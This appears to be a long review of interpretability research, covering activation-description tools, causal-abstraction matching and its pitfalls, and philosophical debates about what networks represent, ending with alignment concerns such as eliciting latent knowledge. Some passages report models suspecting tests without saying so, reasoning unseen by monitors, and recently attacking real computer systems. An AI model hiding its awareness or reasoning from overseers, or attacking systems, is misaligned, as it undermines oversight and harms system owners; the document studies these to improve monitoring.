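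Editing the description can provide such evidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed a description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activation. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description suggested that the model was about to use "rabbit" as the rhyme. When the researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" and changed related words to match, the new rhyme appeared about half the time. This shows that the description affects the output, but an edit that only made the word "mouse" more likely would have the same effect.

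Another experiment tests something closer to a proposition. The prompt included a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus usually gave an even number. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description so that even numbers earned a penalty instead of a reward, and odd answers became more common than with a random vector. The edit contained no number that Opus could have copied into its answer. They see this as evidence that the description captures a belief about the situation.

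However, the edit might work by reducing the influence of reward in general, which would also lead the model to do what the user asked. An edit stating that odd numbers earn a penalty would separate the two explanations. Odd answers should become rarer if the model uses the connection between the penalty and odd numbers, but should again become more common if only the word "penalty" matters. The original effect also depended on small details of the prompt, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not reproduce it on Anthropic's public interface.

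The reconstructor allows a similar test without changing the model's behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that shuffling the points in a description, paraphrasing it or translating it into French reduced the score only slightly, so the system doesn't seem to rely on a hidden code. Swapping the names in "Ann loves Pete" changes the fact while using the same words. If the swap lowered the score much more than a paraphrase does, the activation would contain something that distinguishes the two facts. That difference might still be only the order of the names, so the test should include "Pete is loved by Ann", which reverses the order but states the original fact.

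### The change of priorities at Anthropic

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its main long-term aim of decomposing networks into interpretable components and describing how these interact. The team now concentrates on work that can help with AI safety immediately or within about 18 months. One reason is that models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output is becoming a less dependable way to catch problems. Another is the need to investigate why models have behaved badly, as when they recently attacked real computer systems. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

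The change affects what evidence researchers are likely to produce, because a monitor can be useful without settling any structural claim. For example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether descriptions of activations suggested that Opus 4.6 suspected a test. In 10 of 16 evaluations, they found such signs in more than 5% of transcripts, and in 7 of those 10 the model never wrote that it suspected a test. This finding is useful even if the activation holds just a direction for "test-like situation" rather than a proposition. But a claim about tuples needs evidence about the geometry of representations or the algorithms a model uses, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say their autoencoders can't currently reveal.

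Lindsey reports that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has been difficult, but that translating activations into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already runs monitors built on such tools on its deployed models, though the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

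## How easily a causal match can be obtained

Most of the evidence for binding tags, order numbers and abstract roles has the same form. Researchers describe a simple algorithm, swap part of a network's activations between two inputs, and find that the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The theory of causal abstraction defines such a match exactly, so researchers can study how often they would find one in a network that doesn't use the algorithm. That depends heavily on how freely they may choose what to swap.

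### Matching a network to an algorithm

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains the method with a network that adds three numbers. One hypothesis is that the network first computes S = x + y at a location L and then adds z. To test this, researchers run the algorithm on (1, 2, 3) but give S the value it has for (4, 5, 6), so the output is 9 + 3 = 12. They then run the network on (1, 2, 3) with the activation at L replaced by the one from (4, 5, 6). If the hypothesis is right, the network will also output 12. It would output 15 if L held the finished sum, and 6 if L held nothing relevant. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if the outputs agree for every pair of inputs and every variable.

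A claim of this kind needs an algorithm A, an alignment that assigns each variable of A to a part of the network, and a score. The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of pairs of a base input b and a source input s for which

N(b, with L taken from s) = A(b, with V taken from s)

where N is the network's output and L is the part aligned with the variable V.

Consider an algorithm for "Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam. What does Ann love?" that has one variable, P, the position of the queried pair:

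1. Find the clause with the name in the question, and set P to its number.
2. Output the food in clause P.

Here P is 1 and the answer is "pie". If the source question is about the second clause, P is 2 there, and giving P that value in the base question makes the algorithm answer "jam". If we align P with the residual stream at the last token, the network matches the algorithm on this pair when the patch makes the network answer "jam" too.

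The score needs a baseline. If the questions ask about each clause equally often, P is the same for base and source in half of the pairs. The algorithm predicts no change for those pairs, so a patch that did nothing would score 50%.

A perfect score can also be trivial. As *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes, any circuit is an interpretation of itself, so an algorithm has to be simpler than the network to be useful. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish an explanation that gives the same outputs as a model from one whose steps match the model's own. Causal abstraction is meant to test the steps, but it does so by observing outputs under intervention, so an algorithm could match without having the right steps.

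### Learning what to swap

A network need not keep P in a few particular neurons. Distributed alignment search, which Geiger and others developed later, looks for it in a learned subspace:

1. Multiply the base and source activations by a matrix R that rotates the space.
2. Replace the first k entries of the rotated base activation with those of the rotated source activation.
3. Rotate the result back and let the network continue.
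4. Adjust R by gradient descent to make the output more like the algorithm's, and repeat with other pairs.

If k is 1, the edit is

h′ = h_b + (v · h_s − v · h_b) v

where h_b and h_s are the base and source activations and v is a direction of length 1. The edit gives the base activation the source's value along v and leaves everything at right angles to v alone.

The search is trained to match the algorithm's predictions, so a high score on the training pairs is weak evidence. Researchers therefore compute the score on held-out pairs, but the result still depends on which kinds of map they allow in the search.

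### Any algorithm, almost any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the rotation can be any invertible function φ, however complicated. They proved that a perfect match then always exists under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
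- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that would produce it.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to give each variable a neuron of its own in the right order, with at least one neuron left over in each layer.
- The network solves the task when nobody intervenes.

These are fairly mild. The second, for example, holds with probability 1 for transformers with random weights, if one ignores rounding.

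The proof works because φ can contain a lookup table. Suppose φ turns the activation for text 7 into (7, 7) and the activation for text 12 into (12, 12). Taking the first entry from text 12 and the second from text 7 gives (12, 7). No text produces this pair, so we can choose where the inverse of φ sends it. If the algorithm predicts "jam" for this combination, we send (12, 7) to an activation that makes the network output "jam". Doing this for every combination gives a perfect score. Here φ finds the clause number in one text and looks up the food in the other, while the network only needs to give the texts different activations and be able to output "jam".

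The theorem guarantees a perfect match even with an absurd algorithm. For example, an algorithm could use a variable V to record whether a text has an even number of letters, then give the right food if V is correct for the text and the wrong food if it isn't. V is always correct in ordinary runs, so this algorithm solves the task and the theorem applies to it.

A map that exists may still be impossible to learn, so Sutter and colleagues also ran experiments. One used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The algorithm has one variable, whether the giver is the first or second person named. They fitted maps to Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters, of which only the two largest learn the task. Non-linear maps reached 100% on models of every size with random weights. These models can't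 do the task, so they don't meet the theorem's fifth assumption.

In a second experiment, a small network received four vectors and output whether the first two were equal if and only if the last two were. The match got much worse in the third layer with rotations but not with non-linear maps, so the drop may not show where the network keeps the two comparisons. The most complex maps scored over 80% on an untrained network, compared with about 50% for guessing.

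For one algorithm, which stored a copy of the first vector, no kind of map scored far above 50%. The maps were probably too small, since one trained on only 1,000 examples scored over 99% on those same examples. The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that a researcher will find one by accident.

### Restricting the map

The safest way to restrict the map is not to learn one. The experiments that separated a clause number from a pointer patched the whole residual stream at one token, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. Feng and Steinhardt calculated the difference between two binding tags from average activations and did not search for an edit that produced the predicted answers. The problem mainly affects claims that depend on a learned subspace.

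The usual reply for those claims is to allow only linear maps, which can't store a large lookup table. In the largest Pythia model, linear maps matched almost perfectly only late in training, roughly as the model learned the task. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they can't formally justify the intuition. The linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they may do part of the task themselves.

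Restricting the search to linear maps assumes that networks keep each variable in a linear subspace. Sutter and colleagues list evidence against that, including days of the week arranged in a circle, numbers arranged in a helix, and recurrent networks that store sequences non-linearly. The recurrent networks are a more serious counterexample than the circle, which lies in a plane, so a linear map that swaps two dimensions can still turn Monday into Thursday. If a linear search fails, the variable may be absent or stored non-linearly, or the researcher may have chosen the wrong variable, as happened with black and white discs in Othello.

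Another reply is to require the map to work on new inputs. In the main Pythia experiment, the test sentences were new but the names were not. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, they could no longer match the random 410-million-parameter model. The trained model still gave a perfect match with a non-linear map and a fairly good one with a linear map. This is the best evidence that a match can reveal something about what a network has learned. The test assumes that the network encodes new cases in the same way as old ones, and it depends on holding out the right part of the input, which here was the names. A larger map trained on many more names might also learn a general method itself and pass the test.

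One could also penalise complex maps. A one- or two-layer map eventually gave a perfect match for the large Pythia model, but only after much more training than an eight-layer map needed, so the complexity required is informative. Penalising complexity assumes that a network keeps what it uses in a form that its next few layers can read easily, which seems reasonable, since those layers have limited power too. But nobody has a principled way to weigh accuracy against complexity. This is the dilemma of the title, and researchers never settled the same question for probes. Ayonrinde and Jaburi connect explanation with compression, which suggests counting the size of the map as part of the explanation. They add that a zip file also compresses the original but doesn't help anyone understand it.

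### Patches that wake an inactive pathway

Even a single direction found by a linear search can mislead. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes how a patch can combine a direction that carries information the model doesn't use with one that could change the output but normally doesn't.

Suppose part of a network has an activation with two entries. The first is 1 when the question is about clause 1 and −1 when it is about clause 2, but no later layer uses it. The second is 0 for every text, but a positive value would push the network towards "pie" and a negative one towards "jam". The network computes its answers from other activations. Patching either entry alone doesn't change the answer, because the first has no effect on later layers and the second is the same for every text.

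Now patch along the diagonal, v = (1, 1)/√2, with base (1, 0) and source (−1, 0). The values along v are 1/√2 and −1/√2, so the edit adds −√2 · v = (−1, −1), and the patched activation is

(1, 0) + (−1, −1) = (0, −1)

The second entry is now negative and pushes the network towards "jam", as the hypothesis about clause numbers predicts. But no text produces (0, −1), and this part of the network does not affect ordinary answers.

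Makelov and colleagues found such a case in GPT-2 Small, using sentences in which Mary and John go to a store, John gives something to Mary, and the model has to supply Mary's name. Earlier work had found that the MLP in layer 8 contributes little to this task, but Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find a direction there that seemed to encode the order of the two names. They compared it with a direction in the residual stream. The MLP's hidden activation has 3,072 entries and its output only 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activation can't affect anything later in the model. The table shows the percentage by which each patch reduced the model's average log-odds preference for the right name, so 100% means that no preference remains on average.

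| What the patch replaced | Reduction in preference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP activation | −8% | 0% |
| The learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the part that later layers can't read | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The learned residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part that the next components can't read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The first two rows are a warning sign because patching a direction inside the MLP had a large effect, although replacing the entire activation had almost none. The residual-stream direction kept most of its effect when Makelov and colleagues removed the unread part, so it is a much better candidate for what the model uses. They also show that patches of this kind are nearly equivalent to small edits of a weight matrix, which may explain why ROME can change a fact at layers where the model doesn't seem to store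 it.

*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) objects that this definition can also classify intuitive and desirable explanations as illusions. It attributes the cases found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their patches. A direction that a network uses may include a part that later layers ignore, so finding such a part is weak evidence of an illusion.

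A toy network in the original paper shows why the dispute is hard to settle. It turns an input x into (x, 0, x) and outputs twice the second entry plus the third, so it returns x. Take x = 3 and patch from an input of 5. Replacing the third entry gives (3, 0, 5) and an output of 5. Patching along the diagonal of the first two entries gives (4, 1, 3), and the output is again 2 + 3 = 5. The third entry looks like the real variable, but Makelov and colleagues concede in a footnote that rotating the axes would make the diagonal look real and the third entry look artificial. They argue that in a real model such a rotation would have to mix separate components, such as an MLP and the residual stream. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether the components engineers designed are the right units. It may also have narrowed, since Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, is also an author of the paper's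 conference version (Makelov, Lange et al., 2024).

### Parasite features

Sutter, Yao and colleagues showed in *Parasite Features* (November 2026) that the problem can occur without an inactive direction. They tested an algorithm that neither English speakers nor Pythia-1B follow, in which a sentence about a man takes "is" and a sentence about a woman takes "are". But Pythia-1B has a direction that separates men from women and another that controls the verb's number, and a linear map can join them.

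A linear map is more permissive than a rotation here because it can read along one direction and write along another:

h′ = h_b + (u · h_s − u · h_b) w, where u · w = 1

A rotation requires u and w to be the same. Suppose instead that u = (1, −0.5) and w = (0, −2). Let the first entry of an activation be −1 for a man and 1 for a woman, and let a positive second entry produce "is" and a negative one "are". Both subjects are singular, so let the man's activation be (−1, 1) and the woman's (1, 1). Patching from the woman into the man gives (−1, 1) + 2 · (0, −2) = (−1, −3), which changes the verb from "is" to "are".

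The maps in the experiments, rotations followed by a linear map of just two dimensions, gave strong effects. Plain rotations worked less well, although the paper proves that they can also produce parasites under stricter conditions.

The more worrying case involves a variable that researchers had seriously proposed. When Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) adds 27 and 64, it might use a variable for whether to carry a one. Patching in that variable from 18 + 11, which has no carry, should turn 91 into 81. Rotations had failed to find the variable, but the slightly freer maps found a match for it. Removing the two dimensions these maps used, however, lowered the model's accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs of dimensions left it at 99.1%. Models can compensate for a missing part, so the small drop alone isn't conclusive. But similar maps could also make the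 carry change the sum by amounts other than ten, which makes the original match hard to take seriously. Llama may still represent the carry in some other form.

### Checks on a claimed match

A high score is therefore a reason to investigate further. *Bucketing the Good Apples* recommends sorting the inputs into groups whose activations can stand in for one another, because a single average hides where the algorithm fails. Several other checks follow from the results above:

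- Patch random directions of the same size, the usual control. This won't expose an illusion or a parasite, since a random direction is unlikely to join the right two directions, so researchers should also patch the whole component and try removing the learned subspace.
- Fit the same kind of map to an untrained network. This would have caught the non-linear maps on Pythia, but it may miss parasites, which can use directions that exist only because of training.
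- Hold out the fillers, such as names, and not just the sentences that contain them.
- Compare rival algorithms on inputs where they predict different outputs, as Gur-Arieh and colleagues did for position, word and pointer. It is also worth asking the search to fit an algorithm that nobody believes. If gender controls the verb as successfully as number does, the score for number means little.
- Predict failures in advance. Researchers often fit a map only to inputs that the model gets right, where many algorithms agree. The prediction that removing one of two pills would make a model lose the other was riskier, and testing it needed no learned map.

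## The dispute over ontological commitment

A match between a network and an algorithm could pass all of these checks and still leave open whether the algorithm's categories, such as people, foods and the relation of loving, belong to the network or only to the researcher who wrote the algorithm. Long before interpretability research began, philosophers argued about similar questions when they asked what a theory implies exists, or what the speaker of an unknown language takes to exist.

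### Quine's criterion

Quine (1948), in *On What There Is*, proposed a test for what a theory is committed to. The first step is to write the theory in logical notation, so that "there are electrons" becomes ∃x Electron(x), or "there is something, x, such that x is an electron". The theory is committed to whatever x has to range over for its statements to be true. Quine's slogan for this was "To be is to be the value of a variable".

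Names and predicates do not by themselves commit a theory to anything. "Some dogs are white" requires white dogs to exist, but not whiteness. "Some zoological species are cross-fertile" does require species to exist, unless someone finds a paraphrase that avoids them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ontological Commitment* explains that Quine sometimes extended the test to ordinary language through paraphrase, so that a theory is committed to a kind of thing only if every acceptable paraphrase of the theory is also committed to it.

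Quine's test is hard to apply to a network. For Quine, a theory is a set of sentences, and according to the encyclopedia, sentences without an interpretation have no commitments. A matrix of weights isn't a sentence, and researchers are still looking for an interpretation of the activations. They can therefore apply the test only after they have found an interpretation, so it can't guide their search.

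The lack of visible variables is a smaller problem. Quine showed in *Variables Explained Away* (1960) that a language can replace variables with operators on predicates and still express everything that quantified sentences can. A network might likewise contain nothing that looks like a variable, yet work in a way best described with "for any entity". Binding tags may be an example, since the same mechanism pairs whatever names and foods a text mentions.

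The paraphrase test is more useful in practice. "There is a black disc on E4" can be paraphrased as "E4 is black", which requires squares to exist but not discs. The experiments on Othello-GPT fit both descriptions, so they give no reason to say that the network is committed to discs.

### What the explanation assumes, what the network distinguishes and what exists

A researcher's explanation of how a model answers "What does Ann love?" may refer to clause numbers, subspaces and attention heads, which are then commitments of the researcher's theory. These commitments are separate from what the network distinguishes, such as whether its activations differ between texts in which Ann loves pie and texts in which she loves jam. Both are separate from what exists. Someone made Ann up for an experiment, but a model could still track her perfectly, and it could fail to track a real person whom the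 researcher's explanation mentions.

Quine's test identifies only what must exist for a statement to be true. He treated the question of whether those things do exist separately. He also pointed out that we can describe an opponent's ontology without accepting it by talking about the opponent's sentences. Researchers can similarly talk about activations without accepting that the things they represent exist. If they say "this state is accurate only if there are two women called Carol", they are committed to the existence of states that can be accurate, but not to the existence of any women called Carol.

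### Rabbits and rabbit stages

Quine's best-known argument against reading objects into someone else's words is in *Word and Object* (1960). A linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past, and naturally translates it as "rabbit". But whenever a rabbit is present, so is a rabbit stage, a brief slice of the rabbit's life, so pointing can't show which of the two the word refers to. A probe can't distinguish them either, because a direction in activation space that is active for every picture of a rabbit is also active for every picture of a rabbit stage.

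The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as the one a minute ago, which would be true of a rabbit but not of a rabbit stage. But the linguist first has to work out which expression means "the same as", and someone who takes "gavagai" to refer to stages can translate that expression as "belongs to the same rabbit as". The speaker's "yes" then fits both translations of "gavagai". Quine concluded that behaviour doesn't settle what words refer to, a thesis known as the inscrutability of reference.

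A more general version uses what Reynolds, in *Proxy Functions and Inscrutability of Reference*, calls Quine's favourite argument for the thesis. A proxy function f assigns a stand-in to each object. Let f take each rabbit to the first stage of its life. Now reinterpret every name as referring to the stand-in of its usual bearer, and every predicate as true of f(x) exactly when it used to be true of x. Suppose there are two rabbits, and brown Flopsy chases white Mopsy:

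| Expression | Ordinary reading | Proxy reading |
|---|---|---|
| "Flopsy" | the rabbit Flopsy | Flopsy's first stage |
| "is brown" | is brown | is the first stage of a brown rabbit |
| "x chases y" | x chases y | the rabbit that began with x chases the one that began with y |
| "Flopsy chases Mopsy" | true | true |
| "There are exactly two rabbits" | true | true |

Every sentence has the same truth value on both readings, so no pattern of right and wrong answers is evidence for one over the other. Interventions don't distinguish them either. If a researcher swaps the states for Flopsy and Mopsy and the model then outputs that Mopsy chases Flopsy, both readings predict the change.

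The last two rows also show how much structure the argument leaves intact. Because f gives different rabbits different stand-ins, it preserves how many things there are and who chases whom. Structural claims are mostly about this pattern, such as whether a network keeps items separate and puts each in the right role. The argument leaves open whether an item is a rabbit or the first stage of one, but it doesn't cast doubt on there being a separate item.

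Because one rabbit has many stages, researchers can get evidence that Quine's linguist lacked about whether a model represents the rabbit or its stages. Suppose they give the model a story in which a rabbit with a sore paw disappears behind a bush and comes out again. If the model reuses one stored item for the rabbit, a single edit to that item should change every later answer about the paw. If the model creates a new item for each appearance and links them, researchers should be able to break the link without changing the items. Quine could reply that even a single persistent item might refer to a series of stages, but a series that plays this role is hard to distinguish from a rabbit.

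Räz (2022), in *Emergence of Concepts in DNNs?*, applies Quine's argument to methods that name a neuron after the image regions that activate it most. A region that contains a plane also fits the description "a tube with wings". This problem is milder than the one about rabbits, since researchers can look for planes that don't resemble winged tubes, or winged tubes that aren't planes. Räz agrees that letting researchers choose their own sets of examples reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

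### Features without objects

P. F. Strawson, in *Individuals* (1959), described statements that need no objects. "It is raining" places a feature, rain, here and now without mentioning a thing that rains, and "there is coal here" works the same way. Quine treated mass terms (such as "water") similarly, and PhilPapers' *Ontological Commitment* describes their status in his work as "pre-individuative", meaning prior to any division into individuals.

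A speaker could report rabbits in this style too, with a sentence like "it is rabbiting here". Strawson argued that to move from this to talk of individual rabbits, the speaker needs a way to tell one rabbit from another and to recognise the same one again. "More rabbit" could mean a second rabbit, a bigger one, or the first one coming back.

Much of the evidence about networks fits this kind of description. The Golden Gate Bridge feature marks that the bridge, or something associated with it, is present at a token. Othello-GPT represents black at E4, and a vision-language model may represent red on the left. Even pairing a clause number with a food could amount to representing "pie in the first clause". By Quine's test, these descriptions would be committed to squares, positions and clauses, but not to discs, shapes or people.

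To refute the feature-placing account, researchers would need cases in which the right answer depends on which of two similar things is which after both have moved. Better decoding of the same features wouldn't be enough. The entity index that Dai and colleagues decoded from repeated mentions is only a first step towards such evidence.

### When structure is too easy to find

Inscrutability does not rule out shared structure, so one could fall back on the claim that a network shares only the structure of what it represents. Bertrand Russell similarly argued in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927) that science reveals only the structure of the physical world. The mathematician Max Newman replied in 1928 that this claim, taken alone, has almost no content.

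In a three-item chain, the first thing is related to the second and the second to the third. For a spoon, the Moon and last Tuesday, the set of pairs {(spoon, Moon), (Moon, last Tuesday)} is a relation with this structure. We can construct such a relation from any three things, and one with any other structure if there are enough things. The claim that some relation has a given structure therefore implies only that there are enough things. By the same reasoning, it is trivial that some relation among a network's activations has the structure of who loves whom.

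The standard reply restricts which relations count. One version allows only causal relations. Another, based on the work of David Lewis, allows only natural relations rather than arbitrary lists of pairs. A sensible restriction for networks is to count only relations that later parts of the network respond to. The match between a pointer and an address qualifies because attention computes it, but the distances that the structural probe for syntax measures may not.

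Hilary Putnam made a related argument about computation in *Representation and Reality* (1988). Suppose a rock passes through four physical states, r₁, r₂, r₃ and r₄, and a program goes through the states A, B, A, B. If we define A as "r₁ or r₃" and B as "r₂ or r₄", the rock runs the program, and each state causes the next. With suitable definitions, almost any object runs any program of this kind.

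The usual answer is that an object implementing a program must also behave as the program specifies in circumstances that didn't occur. The definitions cover only the four states that occurred, so they give no reason to expect the rock to follow the program from a different state. In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996), Chalmers argued that this requirement is still too weak, because a rock with a clock and a dial could meet it for programs without inputs. He therefore required the program's separate variables to correspond to separate parts of the object, and those parts to affect one another as the program specifies.

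Interchange interventions test what a network would have done if its activations had been different, so they rule out Putnam's rock. But Sutter and colleagues' theorem shows that an interpretation can still pass these tests too easily if the maps are unrestricted. As with Newman's argument, the solution has to limit what counts as a part. The researcher chooses this limit, but the choice is less arbitrary for a network than for a rock, because later layers can use some combinations of activations much more easily than others.

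### Propositions that are not sentences

Chalmers takes a more permissive view of what a network might represent. His paper *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* separates finding concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, from finding propositions, such as that the bridge is large. On his view, a system can have contents that aren't structured like sentences, and it doesn't need a language of thought (a set of internal sentences with parts of their own) to have them. For example, a mouse's internal map can be right or wrong about the world, and we can specify its content as a spatial layout or as a set of possible worlds (ways things could be).

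Representing a proposition in this sense requires less structure than representing a tuple. Suppose Ann and Pete each love either pie or jam, which gives four possible worlds. The proposition that Ann loves pie is the set of the two worlds in which she does. A single direction could have this content if the activation along it is positive in those two worlds and negative in the others, even though no part of the direction stands for Ann. "Ann loves pie" and "Pie is loved by Ann" correspond to the same set, so the content doesn't specify an order for Ann and pie. A researcher could therefore show that a model represents that Ann loves pie without showing that it stores the tuple (Ann, loves, pie).

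Chalmers notes that theories of content usually appeal to the information a state carries, the use the system makes of it, or both. Millière and Buckner put most weight on use and want evidence of it from interventions. In one of their examples, Ravfogel and colleagues changed BERT's vector for a verb so that probes placed the verb inside or outside a relative clause, then measured how this affected BERT's choice between singular and plural verbs. If BERT's agreement errors change as linguistic theory predicts, that suggests the model uses clause boundaries.

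This is a good way to show that a distinction affects what the model does. But it can't be used to tell apart contents that predict the same changes, such as a rabbit and its stand-in, or to show whether the state has parts. Harding's criteria have the same limits.

### Idealised models and the format of thought

Some philosophers doubt that the parts of a network correspond to parts of the world. In *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, Duede (2023) uses "represent" in the sense in which a scientific model represents its subject, and argues that networks should be regarded only as highly idealised models. He compares them to a lattice gas, which models a fluid on a grid and reproduces large-scale patterns of flow, even though real fluids have no such grid.

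Othello-GPT is a partial counterexample, because researchers can read and edit its board square by square. But Duede counts a model as fine-grained only if most of its components have an interpretation, and nobody has shown that for Othello-GPT. His scepticism is more persuasive about single neurons. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, also finds the evidence for concepts in individual units weak, but thinks networks probably learn some human and some non-human concepts.

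In *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*, Kieval argues that probes and patching may explain how a network works without giving scientists a model from which they can draw conclusions about the world. This point is easy to confuse with Duede's. The limitation Kieval describes is a problem for someone who wants to learn chemistry from a network, but it doesn't count against claims about what the network itself distinguishes.

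In *What Do Language Models Model?*, Klein (2025) argues that transformers lack the format that structured thought needs. A list adds order to a set, and a tree or graph adds further structure. Klein thinks human language requires the structure of a tree or graph. "Fish" is a verb in "To fish, you need a rod" and a noun in "To fish, you are a giant", but a left-to-right model must compute the same vector at "fish" in both, because the vector depends only on the words up to that point. Klein infers that the residual stream supports at most a list.

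Klein grants that this argument isn't conclusive, because later positions could carry the structure, but he sees no obvious way for each position to hold a whole tree. Each position may not need to, because every edge of a tree joins two words, and the later word can store a pointer to the earlier one. Together the positions would then encode the whole tree, with each storing only its edges to earlier words. The pointers and addresses that Prakash and colleagues describe in Llama look like this kind of mechanism. Klein archived his paper as an unfinished draft that he wasn't entirely happy with, and its examples come from OpenAI's first GPT.

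### Theories of representation for AI

The 2026 conference talk *Representational Explanation for Deep Artificial Neural Networks* is about which theory of representation could apply to AI. Existing theories mostly concern animals. They require internal states that carry information about the world and acquired that function through natural selection. According to the talk, these theories are unlikely to apply fully to today's AI systems, which learn mainly from human-made text and pictures and whose training may not be the right kind of selection.

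An adjusted theory could accept contact with the world through human texts, but it would then have to show that a model's states are about rabbits and not just about what people write about rabbits. This difficulty seems worse for stored facts than for binding, because when a prompt invents a person named Ann, there is nothing outside the text to be right or wrong about. A completely new theory might turn out to be the adjusted one after all, or it might lose the justification for borrowing methods from cognitive science.

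Structuralists would give less weight to the question of what the objects are, because they understand objects through their positions in a structure. On this reading, the network's Ann is whatever occupies a certain place in a pattern of tags and questions. Proxy functions are then harmless because they preserve the pattern, but Newman's argument becomes more serious because the claim is now only about the pattern.

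Structuralists also disagree about whether science discovers structures or people impose them. *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning* (Culcu, 2025) classified five machine learning papers and found that three treated structure as something people impose and none as something in nature. One person did all the classifying, and none of the five papers reports experiments like those on binding tags, so the result is weak evidence of what interpretability researchers assume.

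### Real structure or useful description

A realist can answer many of these doubts by proposing that a structure is really in the network if it explains interventions and errors that rival descriptions don't. In Tang and colleagues' test with two pills, the hypothesis that models put a mark on the word "pill" correctly predicted that they would often lose both, whereas a separate record of each pill would have kept the second one in its box. This mark is hard to dismiss as a projection of human categories, because people would see two separate pills and expect the second to stay in its box.

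The realist's test can only compare a hypothesis with the rivals that someone has thought of. The best of these hypotheses may still be false, a problem Räz calls the "bad lot", using a term from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen. In research on binding, for example, a clause number seemed to be a sufficient explanation until researchers tested longer lists. Räz recommends checking whether several imperfect methods agree, but their agreement is weaker evidence if they share an assumption, such as that networks store everything linearly.

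Instrumentalists judge a description only by its usefulness. Williams and colleagues come close to this view when they criticise the search for "One True Decomposition" of a network. Sparse autoencoders of different sizes divide the same activations into coarser or finer features, and nobody has a principled reason to call one division correct. Williams and colleagues suggest judging a division by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention in a given context. Chalmers is also a pluralist about explanation, and accepts that an algorithmic explanation will often predict better than one in terms of beliefs and goals.

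A structural claim needs more support than usefulness for one purpose. The description "the fact is stored in this layer" was useful for editing facts with ROME, yet the successful edits gave no good reason to believe it. An instrumentalist can reply that the description fails as a guide to other experiments. But an instrumentalist who requires success across all the predictions and interventions that matter is asking for nearly the same evidence as a realist.

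Daniel Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) takes this middle position. In the Game of Life, cells on a grid switch on and off by a fixed rule, and a group of five live cells called a glider travels diagonally across the grid. Gliders are not part of the rule, but anyone who tracks them can predict the grid with far less work, and Dennett counts such patterns as real. By this standard, discs add nothing to an account of Othello-GPT that already includes squares.

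Quine is hard to place on either side. In *On What There Is*, he says we attribute an earlier and a later round impression to one penny because this simplifies our account of experience, and he calls physical objects a convenient myth from the standpoint of experience alone. Yet in a reply to the philosopher J. J. C. Smart, he wrote that calling molecules and wombats posits is not to deny that they are real. Someone could likewise call a binding tag a posit without denying that it is real.

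### Finding a model's own categories

The dispute has practical consequences for AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue what people intend. People state their intentions in their own categories, such as patients or diamonds, but a model may use different ones. Alignment researchers use "ontology identification" for the task of finding a model's categories and "ontology mismatch" for the problem of translating between those categories and ours.

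In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), Christiano, Cotra and Xu imagine an AI that guards a diamond and predicts what the security cameras will show. They want it to report whether the diamond is still there. Researchers could train a reporter on cases that people can check, but it might instead learn to report whether a person watching the footage would think the diamond is there. The two answers are the same in all the cases that people judge correctly, but differ when a thief puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera.

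This ambiguity resembles the one between rabbits and their stand-ins, but it is much more dangerous, because "the diamond is there" and "it looks as if the diamond is there" disagree in exactly the cases a monitor is meant to catch. The two readings of "Flopsy" agree in every possible case, so nobody has to choose between them before trusting a monitor. Experiments can separate the two readings about the diamond, but only if the researchers think of the alternative and can construct a case in which they know the truth.

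A network may also have no single set of categories. DINOv2 mostly separated similar cars in its middle layers but grouped them in its last ones. Whether its categories include individual cars therefore depends on the layer, and researchers then need to check which layer affects the behaviour they care about. If Freiesleben is right that networks also learn non-human concepts, some categories will have no counterpart in our vocabulary, and a probe for the nearest human concept may work only on familiar inputs.

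Finding the right concepts isn't enough for safety either. Chalmers points out that the concepts "kill" and "humans" could be active whether a system represents "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans", and that it matters whether a proposition is a goal or a belief. Many dangerous mistakes would also involve particular people or things. Suppose a hospital assistant learns that one of two identical vials is contaminated and that a nurse has thrown it away. If the model handles vials as CodeLlama handles pills, it may treat both as gone. A researcher who assumes that the model divides the scene as we do would look for a separate record of each vial, and might decode one that the model never uses.
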